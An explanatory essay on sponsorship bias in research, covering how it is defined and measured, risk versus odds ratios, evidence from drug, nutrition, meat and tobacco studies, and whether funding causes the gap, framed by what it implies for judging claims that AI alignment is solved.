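# Sponsorship bias in research and what it implies for AI alignment, a field with few funders

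## What is sponsorship bias, and how is it measured?

Sponsorship bias is a systematic shift in the results or conclusions of research towards what suits the sponsor, which is the company, foundation, government or other party that pays for the study. It is also called "funding bias" or the "funding effect". Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where companies often pay for trials of their own products. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of clinical trials. A much-cited 2017 Cochrane synthesis, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that company-sponsored drug and device studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do.

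Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. A few philanthropies fund a large part of it, and so do frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of these companies, or a group close to one, may someday announce that alignment is solved, meaning that people can build very capable systems and be confident that the systems will do what was intended.

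That announcement would have to rest on studies, such as large batteries of tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and analysis of the model's inner workings. Chatting with the model wouldn't be enough, because a system that behaves well in ordinary conversation might behave badly in a situation that no one tried. These studies require salaries, computing time and access to the model, and somebody pays for them. If the funder gains from the answer "solved", readers have to decide how much to discount it.

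### What counts as sponsorship bias

Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an online reference entry, gives the usual definition of sponsorship bias as a tendency for a study's methods and results to support the funder's interests. This is a little loose, because an honest test of a good drug also produces results that support its maker's interests. Under a tighter definition, sponsorship bias is the difference between what the study found and what a study of the same question would have found under a disinterested funder, one who gains nothing from either answer. If the disinterested funder's trial would have come out the same way, there is no sponsorship bias, even if the result favors the company.

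The baseline here is a disinterested study, not the truth itself. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, gave the standard medical definition of bias in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023): a systematic error, or deviation from the truth, in a study's results. By that definition, disinterested studies can be biased too. If every laboratory in a field relies on the same faulty measurement, all of their results are biased, even if sponsorship played no part.

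The counterfactual also holds the question fixed, so it doesn't measure a sponsor's influence over which questions researchers study. A sponsor that pays only for questions with convenient answers can leave the public badly informed without changing any single answer.

Sponsorship bias is distinct from fraud. In the United States, the federal health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (HHS, 2024) covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research with Public Health Service support. It excludes "honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in Report on Research Compliance (2024), a trade newsletter. A company that tests its drug against a weak dose of a rival's has fabricated nothing. Every number in the paper can be true, and the trial can still look better for the company than a disinterested funder's trial would have. *Funding (Sponsorship)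 bias*, a page from the Embassy of Good Science, an online resource on research ethics, blurs this distinction by defining the bias as researchers distorting results or modifying conclusions under pressure from commercial or not-for-profit funders. It is right to include not-for-profits, but it makes misbehaviour by the researcher part of the definition, which the counterfactual definition does not.

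A conflict of interest is different again, because it exists before anyone collects data. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defined it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* reproduces the definition and its examples. Primary interests include the integrity of research and the welfare of patients, while secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends or students. The term describes only a risk, so a researcher with shares in a drug company can still run a fair trial. A trial can also be biased when its analyst has no financial stake in the outcome. For example, a university statistician may correctly analyse a trial in which the company had already set the comparison dose too low.

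### Counting favourable studies

Nobody can observe how a study would have turned out with a different funder, so meta-research, which is research on research, compares it with other studies of the same question. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the typical procedure. Analysts collect trials in one area of treatment, or of one class of drugs, from the published literature or another sample, such as conference abstracts. They then group the trials by declared funder and compare the outcomes. Many analysts think of this as a medical study, with industry funding as the treatment and the body of medical research as the patient.

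Sorting by funder sounds clerical, but it can move the answer a lot. An industry-funded study is one that a company or trade body with a commercial stake in the answer has paid for, wholly or in part. Some papers don't disclose any funder, and the analyst has to put them somewhere. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, an analysis of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks and weight, shows how much can hang on this. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results. With the undisclosed reviews counted as non-industry, the comparison group had one favourable review out of 23, so the industry share was about 17 times as large. Once the analysts dropped the undisclosed reviews, the comparison was one in ten, and the multiple fell to 7.5. (With only four industry reviews, neither figure is at all precise.)

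The next step is coding, in which someone reads each study and classifies it by a rule. For example, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covered 192 trials of statins, a family of cholesterol-lowering drugs. According to Catalog of Bias, a comparison counted as "favourable" if the newer drug did better, "unfavourable" if the older one did better by a statistically significant margin, and "inconclusive" if the difference wasn't significant. An analyst can then combine the last two classes as "not favourable" to get a single ratio.

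Suppose, for example, that 200 trials test whether some type of drug works. Companies that sell the drugs paid for 100 of the trials, and funders with no stake paid for the other 100.

| | Favourable | Not favourable | Share favourable | Odds of favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded trials | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 64/36 = 1.78 |
| Other trials | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 50/50 = 1.00 |

The risk ratio is the share of favourable studies in one group divided by the share in the other. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome counted is often a death or a heart attack, but "risk" here just means the share. The ratio is 0.64 / 0.50 = 1.28, so industry-funded trials are favourable 28 percent more often.

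The odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number that are not favourable. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, here 1.78 / 1.00 = 1.78.

Even with 200 trials, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around the risk ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from just above 1.00 to 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. This imprecision is one reason meta-researchers pool many comparisons before drawing conclusions about the size of the difference.

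### Why 1.78 does not mean "78 percent more likely"

Both ratios correctly describe the same 200 trials. But someone who reads the odds ratio as a risk ratio will wrongly report that industry-funded trials are 78 percent more likely to be favourable, when they are 28 percent more likely.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio differ more when an outcome is common, because odds then grow much faster than risks. A risk of 0.5 equals odds of 1, while a risk of 0.95 equals odds of 19 (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviews). For rare outcomes the two ratios nearly agree. If only 64 in 1,000 industry-funded trials and 50 in 1,000 others were favourable, the risk ratio would be 1.28 and the odds ratio 1.30. Higgins and colleagues warn against misreading odds ratios, especially when risks exceed about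 20 percent, and favourable findings are often far more common than that. In the statin trials, 49 percent of the articles had conclusions favouring the test drug.

An odds ratio can make the difference between two groups of trials look larger than it is. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials paid for by industry alone with trials paid for jointly by industry and others. Results favored the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 industry-only trials (92 percent) and 85 of the 106 jointly funded trials (80 percent). The odds ratio is 2.9, which is easily misread as "almost three times as likely", but the risk ratio is only about 1.15.

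A more famous case concerns reviews of the health effects of second-hand smoke. Catalog of Bias repeats the claim that tobacco-funded reviews were "almost 90 times more likely" to find second-hand smoke harmless. But by the counts on the same page, 29 of 31 reviews by authors with industry ties failed to find harm, against 10 of 75 by authors without them. That makes a risk ratio of 7 and an odds ratio of about 94, so the "90 times" is almost certainly an odds ratio misreported as a risk ratio. A sevenfold difference is still very large. The National Academies proceedings contain a plainer error, reporting a risk ratio of 1.27 from the Cochrane review as "about 30 times more likely" when it means 27 percent more likely.

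Risk ratios also have a ceiling, and they depend on which outcome the analyst counts. If 80 percent of the comparison trials are favourable, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if every industry-funded trial succeeds. In the trials from 2019 to 2022, counting successes gives a ratio of only 1.15. Counting failures instead, 20 percent of the jointly funded trials disappointed the sponsor against 8 percent of the industry-only ones, a ratio of 2.5. The same switch would only invert an odds ratio. It is safest to look for the two underlying shares and treat any ratio as a summary of them.

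### Results and conclusions

A result is favourable when the data support what the sponsor hoped to show, and a conclusion is favourable when the authors interpret the data in a way the sponsor would like. The two usually occur together, but a trial can find no significant difference between two drugs and its authors can still conclude that the new one is a promising option.

Catalog of Bias reports that, among statin trials sponsored by the maker of the newer drug, 66 percent had favourable results and 79 percent had favourable conclusions. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same gap between results and conclusions in papers that synthesise many trials. According to Cochrane's summary, reviews with financial conflicts had favourable conclusions about twice as often as reviews without them (a risk ratio of 1.98, from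 seven studies), with no evidence of a difference in results. Only two studies had compared the results, so the evidence for that second finding is limited.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal studies that industry had not funded. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The confidence interval for this second comparison just includes no difference, so it is suggestive at best.

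Favourable results and favourable conclusions also reach different readers. Bero noted in the National Academies proceedings that systematic reviews and health guidelines need results, while the press and people in a hurry tend to pick up conclusions. "Alignment is solved" would be a very broad conclusion. Even if every test result behind it were accurate, someone would still have had to judge that those results justified it.

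### An association is not yet a cause

The counterfactual definition is causal. It requires that the answer would change if the sponsor changed and the question stayed the same. A risk ratio of 1.28 doesn't establish this, because it only measures a difference between two groups of studies, and the groups may differ in more than who paid. Sponsors choose what to fund, so a company might, for example, drop its weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of the strong ones.

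People who know this still use causal language. The Cochrane review measured an association, but its conclusion is that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results. In a University of Sydney news release, Bero called the review "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies.

Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, thinks the concept of sponsorship bias should be abandoned. He argues that, by Cochrane's own standards, a feature of a study counts as a source of bias only if someone has described the mechanism and shown empirically that it distorts results, and that industry funding meets neither condition. It seems fair to require a demonstrated effect, but requiring a mechanism seems too strong, at least for the counterfactual definition. If changing only the sponsor reliably changed the answer, that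 would be sponsorship bias even if nobody knew how it happened.

*The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* makes a related complaint that the label "industry bias" explains nothing, because any harm from industry money comes through mechanisms that can corrupt research under any funder. This is plausible as a point about explanation, but readers who have only the finished paper can usually see who paid for the research, while the mechanism is often hidden from them.

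In the invented example, the gap between the groups is 14 favourable trials per hundred, but the table can't show how much sponsorship bias there is. That depends on how many favourable results a disinterested funder would have got from the same 100 trials the companies ran. If the companies had dropped their weaker drugs beforehand, and the disinterested funder would have got 60, then sponsorship bias accounts for four of the 14 and the choice of drugs for the other ten. If the disinterested funder would also have got 64, there is no bias. If the companies had taken on unusually hard cases, and the disinterested funder would have got 45, the bias is 19, which is larger than the measured gap.

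## How much more often do industry-funded studies favour the sponsor?

In drug and device research, industry-funded studies favour the sponsor about 1.3 times as often as other studies do. Published figures for nutrition and tobacco research range from about 1.3 to 88, but the 88 is an odds ratio, which comes to about 7 as a risk ratio. The larger figures mostly come from review articles and from studies of products that independent researchers tend to think are harmful.

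### Drugs and medical devices

The best overall figure for medicine comes from the 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, which pooled the results of papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. The review covers 75 papers, including 27 added by a search that ran to 2015. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

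Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results, meaning they found that the product worked, 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). This is close to the ratio of 1.28 in the invented example. If industry studies had succeeded at the same rate as other studies, we would expect 100 favourable results for every 127 they had.

The ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The two ratios come from different sets of papers, so the small difference between them may mean nothing.

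The evidence on side effects is much weaker. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies could report favourable results either less or more often than other studies. Nineteen papers compared the size of the benefit, but they reported it too differently to pool. The 1.27 therefore describes how often industry studies come out favourable and does not mean that drugs look 27 percent better in them.

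Conclusions also matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they agree in 90 of 100 other studies, for example, they would agree in about 75 of 100 industry ones. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of the previous edition, gives the example of corticosteroid studies, which were more likely to conclude that the drugs were safe when industry sponsored them. The finding is a bit fragile, because it rests on six papers in the new edition, and in the previous edition, with five, the interval reached 1.01.

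Lundh and colleagues used standard risk-of-bias ratings, which are checklists of known weaknesses in trials, to test whether industry studies had worse methods than other studies. They found no difference in how studies randomised patients, whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, how many patients dropped out, or whether authors reported outcomes selectively. Industry studies had satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment, 1.25 times as often (1.05 to 1.50). They concluded that there is an industry bias that these ratings can't explain. The finding also fits the theory that companies run good trials of good drugs, so it doesn't settle the cause. But a clean checklist is weak reassurance, especially since the items compared don't cover whether the rival drug was a fair choice or whether other trials went unpublished.

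The 2017 version was still the one on Cochrane's website in August 2026, and its evidence stops in mid-2015. The figure had been stable up to then. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a published plan for a study of surgical trials, gives the 2012 edition's ratio as 1.32, from 48 papers. The data on highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022 are newer, but they compare industry-only funding with joint funding, so they can't be used to update the Cochrane figure.

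The plan for the surgery study also lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgical fields. Five found a significant association between sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six didn't. The six don't show that surgery is free of sponsorship bias, because a ratio of 1.3 is hard to detect in a small sample and only two of the 11 studies searched for trials systematically.

An older figure makes drug research look much worse. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Bekelman and colleagues, which combined 37 studies and got an odds ratio of 3.6 for pro-industry conclusions. Converting an odds ratio to a risk ratio requires one more number, the share of favourable studies in the comparison group, here called p:

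risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

If half of non-industry studies reach favourable conclusions, an odds ratio of 3.6 is equivalent to a risk ratio of 1.57. If 65 percent do, it is equivalent to 1.34, which is Cochrane's figure. So the 3.6 and the 1.34 may well be measures of the same gap.

### Food and drink

Lesser and colleagues studied soft drinks, juice and milk, partly because they thought bias might be more likely where the health effects were controversial and the industry was large and profitable. Their figure is therefore a poor guide to the average nutrition study, but their method was careful. They collected 206 articles from 1999 to 2003. Two of the researchers classed each conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable without knowing who had paid for the study, and a third classed the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. They also recognised that a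 sponsor can benefit from findings against a competitor, as when a dairy group pays for research that makes soft drinks look bad, and they classed one article as favourable to its sponsor for this reason.

Only 111 of the articles Lesser and colleagues examined declared a sponsor, and about a third of those had mixed funding. According to Katan's (2007) commentary on the paper, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, the main comparison was between 24 articles with only industry funding and 52 with no industry funding. Excluding neutral articles, the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 7.61, with an interval from 1.27 to 45.73. Lesser and colleagues describe industry-funded articles as "approximately four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

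The trials in the sample are easier to interpret. None of the 16 industry-funded trials reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 others. Industry-funded trials were therefore 1.58 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion (16 of 16 against 12 of 19). This risk ratio is larger than the drug figure but far below eight.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, looked instead at systematic reviews, papers that search for and summarise all the studies on a question. They found 17 reviews on whether sugar-sweetened drinks cause weight gain, with 18 conclusions because one review reached different answers for adults and children. Two researchers classed the conclusions without knowing about the authors' funding, and agreed 93 percent of the time. When the authors had financial ties to food companies,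 five of six conclusions were that the evidence didn't establish a link, compared with two of 12 when they had none. The risk ratio was 5.0 (1.29 to 19.34), and it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for publication year and the journal's standing.

The sixth review with industry ties concluded that cutting down on caloric drinks may help with weight. Its declared tie was to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, had little reason to defend soda. The five reviews with ties to sugar and soft-drink interests, such as Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Tate and Lyle, all found no clear link. This makes the pattern look even stronger, although with only six reviews, one or two different conclusions would change the ratio a lot.

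*Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, 2025) systematically reviewed 44 clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. According to Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?*, 29 of the trials had funding from industry groups such as the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, and 15 had no industry links. Of the independent trials, 11 had results unfavourable to meat and four were neutral. Of the industry-linked trials, six had favourable results and 23 were neutral.

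López-Moreno and colleagues report an "odds ratio" of 3.75 (1.62 to 8.67) for a favourable or neutral result, but this appears to be a mislabelled risk ratio. All 29 industry-linked trials had such a result, compared with four of the 15 others, which gives a risk ratio of 3.75. The standard formula for a risk ratio also gives the published interval. Industry-linked trials were therefore nearly four times as likely as the others to report a favourable or neutral result.

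The 3.75 figure counts neutral results as favourable to the industry. That seems fair, since beef is suspected of being unhealthy and its producers gain from a finding of no difference. But a trial's result also depends on what people ate instead of the meat. When trials compared red meat with other animal protein, 16 of 23 found a neutral effect, and when they compared it with plant protein, 7 of 10 found an unfavourable one. A trial that replaces beef with chicken can therefore disagree with one that replaces it with beans, even if both are accurate.

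The newest study of meat is much broader. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, covered research from 2014 to 2023 on meat and health in general. Of 500 studies, 78 had industry involvement, and the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8), according to the abstract as reproduced by TABLE (2026), a website about food systems. The abstract also words this as "16 times more likely", and the press repeated it. Carile (2026), in *Los estudios vinculados a la industria promueven desproporcionadamente el consumo de carne*, gives the underlying shares as 69 percent for studies with industry links and 9 percent for independent ones. That makes a risk ratio of about 7.7. (The same shares would give an odds ratio of about 22, so the 16.4 probably comes from a slightly different comparison.)

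The size of the gap depends heavily on how the analyst identifies industry ties. Faunalytics' *Meat Industry Influence On Nutrition Research*, a summary of the same study, reports favourable conclusions in 57 percent of studies that declared a meat-industry conflict and 16 percent of those that declared none. The ratio based on declared conflicts alone is therefore only about 3.6. Nearly half of the studies with meat-industry funding declared no conflict, so relying on declarations puts some of them in the wrong group and makes the gap look smaller.

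*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres et al., 2016) found a more modest difference. It covered literature up to October 2015 and included 12 reports that compared industry-sponsored nutrition research with other research. Eight of these, covering 340 studies, looked at conclusions. The pooled risk ratio for conclusions favouring the sponsor was 1.31 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72), which just missed statistical significance. Two reports tested whether sponsorship was associated with statistically significant results, and neither found that it was. One report found that industry-sponsored studies of soft drinks gave smaller estimates of harm.

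This estimate is nearly identical to Cochrane's 1.34 for drug conclusions, though less certain because there was less data to pool, so it shouldn't be read as showing no effect in nutrition. It does undermine the idea that a ratio of five or more is normal for food research. The high figures come from studies of sugary drinks and meat, contested products that researchers had some reason to examine first. For a nutrition study picked at random, 1.3 is probably a better guess, but the evidence on results, as opposed to conclusions, is thin.

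### Second-hand smoke

The famous tobacco figure comes from *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998), which examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995, found through medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without seeing identifying details. The assessors and one of the paper's authors classed each review's conclusion as "harmful" or "not harmful". A reviewer counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored, which is a looser test than whether the industry paid for the particular review.

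Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with industry affiliations wrote 29 of the 39. Barnes and Bero had expected that the "not harmful" reviews would tend to be poor in quality, come from symposium proceedings without peer review, and have industry-affiliated authors, according to Bero's later account of the work, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Once the analysis took all the factors into account, only affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds ratio for industry affiliation was 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5.

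The Catalog of Bias counts (29 of 31 affiliated reviews against 10 of 75 others) give a risk ratio of about 7, as does the formula above. Even 31 out of 31 would have raised the ratio only to 7.5.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item from the time, reported the odds ratio as "88 times more likely". Bero's own account reverses the comparison, with "not harmful" reviews about 90 times more likely to have industry funding. Reversing the comparison changes the risk ratio but not the odds ratio. In Bero's direction the risk ratio is about 25, because 29 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews had affiliated authors, compared with two of the other 67.

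The BMJ item also reports that three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding. Some of the ten "not harmful" reviews by supposedly unaffiliated authors may therefore have had industry ties that Barnes and Bero didn't know about, which would make the true gap wider.

### The figures side by side

An asterisk marks risk ratios and intervals calculated from the published counts or shares. "Industry" includes authors with industry ties wherever the original study counted them.

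| Field | Unit of study | Outcome counted | Industry v other | Effect (risk ratio unless stated) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices (Cochrane) | Drug and device studies | Favourable efficacy result | Pooled | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Drugs and devices (Cochrane) | Drug and device studies | Favourable conclusion | Pooled | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Nutrition in general (Chartres and colleagues) | Studies and reviews | Favourable conclusion | Pooled | 1.31 | 0.99–1.72 |
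| Soft drinks, juice, milk (Lesser and colleagues) | Trials and other articles | Favourable v unfavourable conclusion | Not given | Odds ratio 7.61 | 1.27–45.73 |
| Soft drinks, juice, milk (Lesser and colleagues) | Trials only | Conclusion not unfavourable | 16/16 v 12/19 | 1.58* | 1.12–2.23* |
| Red meat and heart risk (López-Moreno and colleagues) | Trials | Result not unfavourable | 29/29 v 4/15 | 3.75 | 1.62–8.67 |
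| Sugary drinks and weight (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | Systematic reviews | No clear link found | 5/6 v 2/12 | 5.0 | 1.29–19.34 |
| Meat and health (Teimouri and colleagues) | Studies of all kinds | Favourable conclusion | 69% v 9% | 7.7* (odds ratio 16.4) | 7.5–35.8 for the odds ratio |
| Passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | Review articles | "Not harmful" | 29/31 v 10/75 | 7.0* (odds ratio 88.4) | 3.9–12.6* |

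### Why reviews and opinion pieces show larger gaps than trials

Some of the difference arises because risk ratios have a ceiling. If 65 percent of independent drug studies are favourable, the ratio can't exceed about 1.5, while for passive smoking it could have reached 7.5. But the gaps for passive smoking and sugary drinks are also larger than the gap for drug trials in percentage points. Affiliated and unaffiliated reviews differed by 80 points on passive smoking and 67 points on sugary drinks. For drug trials, the gap is about 14 points if half of the independent ones succeed.

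Another reason is that reviewers have more choices to make. Researchers reporting a trial can describe a disappointing result generously, but they can't change it. A reviewer decides which studies to include, how much weight each deserves, and how much evidence is enough. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues found that reviews of the same question drew on quite different sets of studies, and that stated inclusion rules explained only part of the difference. Reviewers without conflicts of interest also missed available studies. The reviews with industry ties mostly called the evidence on sugary drinks and weight inconclusive, which is hard to prove wrong. None of the reviews claimed that the drinks help with weight. A claim that alignment is solved would involve similar choices, because somebody would have to decide which tests count and how many clean results are enough.

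Opinion pieces leave even more room for bias, since the author needn't search the literature. Lesser and colleagues cite a study in which Levine and colleagues examined published positions on olestra, a fat substitute. They found that 80 percent of supportive authors had a financial relationship with the manufacturer, compared with 21 percent of neutral authors and 11 percent of critics.

Sponsors can also predict a reviewer's conclusion more reliably than a trial's result, because a scientist's opinion of the existing evidence is often known from earlier papers. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 tobacco industry meeting that proposed teams of scientists in several countries to review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". The industry also sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. Reviews made up 41 percent of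 symposium articles, compared with 10 percent of a sample of journal articles. Of the symposium articles, 46 percent agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20 percent of the journal articles. The industry may have paid people who already agreed with it, so there could be a large gap among reviews even if money changed no one's mind.

The sponsors in these fields also wanted different things. A drug company usually needs evidence that its product works, while a tobacco or soda company only needs people to think the harm is unproven. Teimouri suggested to Carile that meat research is easy to steer for a related reason. Meat does help undernourished people, so a researcher can design a study with a predictable result.

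It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the review format, because most of the reviews in the table concern suspect products and most of the trials concern drugs. The red-meat trials, for example, have a ratio of 3.75, well above the figure for drugs. The closest comparison within one field is in medicine, where Hansen and colleagues found a ratio of 1.98 for favourable conclusions in systematic reviews, against Cochrane's 1.34 for drug and device studies. This suggests that the format has a real effect, but a much smaller one than the jump from 1.3 to 7 would imply.

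## Does the funding cause the difference?

Funding causes part of the difference. Some of the difference arises because companies test stronger drugs than other funders do and compare them with weaker alternatives. But in psychiatric drug trials, a difference remains even when trials with different sponsors compare the same two drugs. Most of that remaining difference probably comes from trials that companies ran and never published.

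### Innocent explanations

Industry-funded trials may succeed more often because companies choose more promising drugs to test. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), so companies have good reason to drop drugs that looked weak in early testing. A government agency has less reason to be selective, and may want to test an old, cheap drug because nobody knows whether it works. If this selection explains the whole difference, industry-funded trials should succeed more often overall, but any given drug should do equally well whoever pays for the trial.

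Companies may also ask different questions from public funders. A company might test whether its drug beats a placebo, while a public funder tests which of two established treatments is better, or whether either one prolongs life. The public funder's questions are less likely to produce a clear win. If this explains the difference, the gap should shrink when analysts compare trials that test the same drug against the same alternative and measure the same outcome.

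*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* partly tests this explanation. Biologics are drugs made from living cells. Results were positive in 85 percent of industry-funded trials and 67 percent of the others. In trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, the shares were 85 and 71 percent. In trials that compared it with placebo or nothing, they were 89 and 80 percent. The gap shrank from 18 points to 14 and 9, as this explanation predicts, and neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant. But only 37 of the trials had no declared industry funding, so the subgroups were probably too small to be conclusive.

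Cancer research offers better support. In a 2004 legal settlement with New York State, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to put the results of all its trials online, published or not. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared GSK's 40 late-stage cancer trials with 77 run by a publicly sponsored Canadian network. The new treatment did better by a statistically significant margin in 42 percent of GSK's comparisons and 25 percent of the network's, a risk ratio of 1.68. Missing trials can't explain the difference, because both sets were complete.

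However, 74 percent of GSK's comparisons were of anti-nausea drugs, compared with 17 percent of the network's. Among anti-nausea trials alone, the benefit was nearly the same in both groups (odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.55, where lower is better). For overall survival, both groups had an odds ratio of 0.91. These subgroups were small, so a real difference could have been missed, but much of the gap seems to come from differences in what the trials tested. The two groups' success rates also became similar in the last decade of the data, which ended in 2010.

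A third possibility is that companies run larger and better trials. A larger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so this explanation predicts more statistically significant results, but not larger estimates of the benefit. It also predicts that the gap will disappear among trials of similar size and quality. The Cochrane risk-of-bias ratings don't settle this because they leave out features such as the choice of dose.

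### The same drugs with opposite winners

For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues took 30 abstracts of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. The maker of one of the drugs had wholly or partly funded each trial. The researchers hid the drugs' names and doses, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors rated which drug did better. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30, and the physicians never disagreed about the winner.

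For some pairs of drugs, each manufacturer had funded its own trials comparing the two. Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and Janssen, which makes risperidone, had both done this, for example. The sponsor's drug won in 18 of the 21 reports on such pairs, so the winner usually changed when the sponsor did.

Companies could produce this pattern by asking different questions. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can run a trial about weight gain against a drug known to cause a lot, while its rival runs one about symptoms, and both abstracts would be accurate. Funding trials only of drugs that are likely to win can't produce the pattern, because olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone on the same measure. Better methods can't easily produce it either, since two good trials of the same comparison should tend to agree.

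The 90 percent figure also describes the abstracts' conclusions rather than the trials' results. The physicians read only abstracts, and a drug counted as the winner even if the abstract described the two as about equal, with a minor advantage for that drug. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled the symptom scores from 78 studies and found that olanzapine was more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. So the data can be combined into a ranking, although pooling would give some average even if the trials' results conflicted badly.

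### Oostrom's test of identical drug pairs

Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, applied the same idea to measured results. She took her trials from two large meta-analyses, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics, whose compilers had searched for every double-blind trial. After she dropped trials with missing information, she had 586, of which 509 were published. The published trials had 1,215 arms. An arm is a group of patients who all get the same treatment.

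An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in the acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement. For antidepressants, efficacy is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually measured at eight weeks. For antipsychotics, it is the average improvement on a symptom scale.

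One of her examples is Effexor, made by Wyeth, against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. To combine many such comparisons, Oostrom estimated this equation:

y_ij = α + β · Sponsor_ij + γ · X_ij + G_d(i),p(j) + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the efficacy of arm i in trial j, measured as its lead over the placebo or, if the pair had no placebo, over the less effective drug. Sponsor_ij is 1 if the arm is sponsored and 0 if it isn't. X_ij contains the publication period and the type of symptom scale, α is a constant, and ε_ij is the error term.

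The term G gives each drug a separate baseline for each pairing. Effexor has one baseline against Prozac and another against placebo, so the equation never compares trials with a weak rival to trials with a strong one. The sponsorship effect, β, is then how much better a drug does against the same rival when its maker is involved.

Oostrom estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. The standard deviation measures the spread of results across arms, so this estimate isn't comparable with the effect sizes psychiatrists usually quote for patients. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial. The average chance across all arms was 39 percent.

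Without the G term, the estimate is 0.38. Giving each drug a single baseline, regardless of its rival, lowers the estimate to 0.18. More than half of the raw gap therefore comes from which treatments have sponsors, partly because companies test more effective drugs and partly because placebos never have a sponsor. Oostrom also found that companies test their drugs against weaker rivals, but accounting for the rival only lowers the estimate from 0.18 to 0.17.

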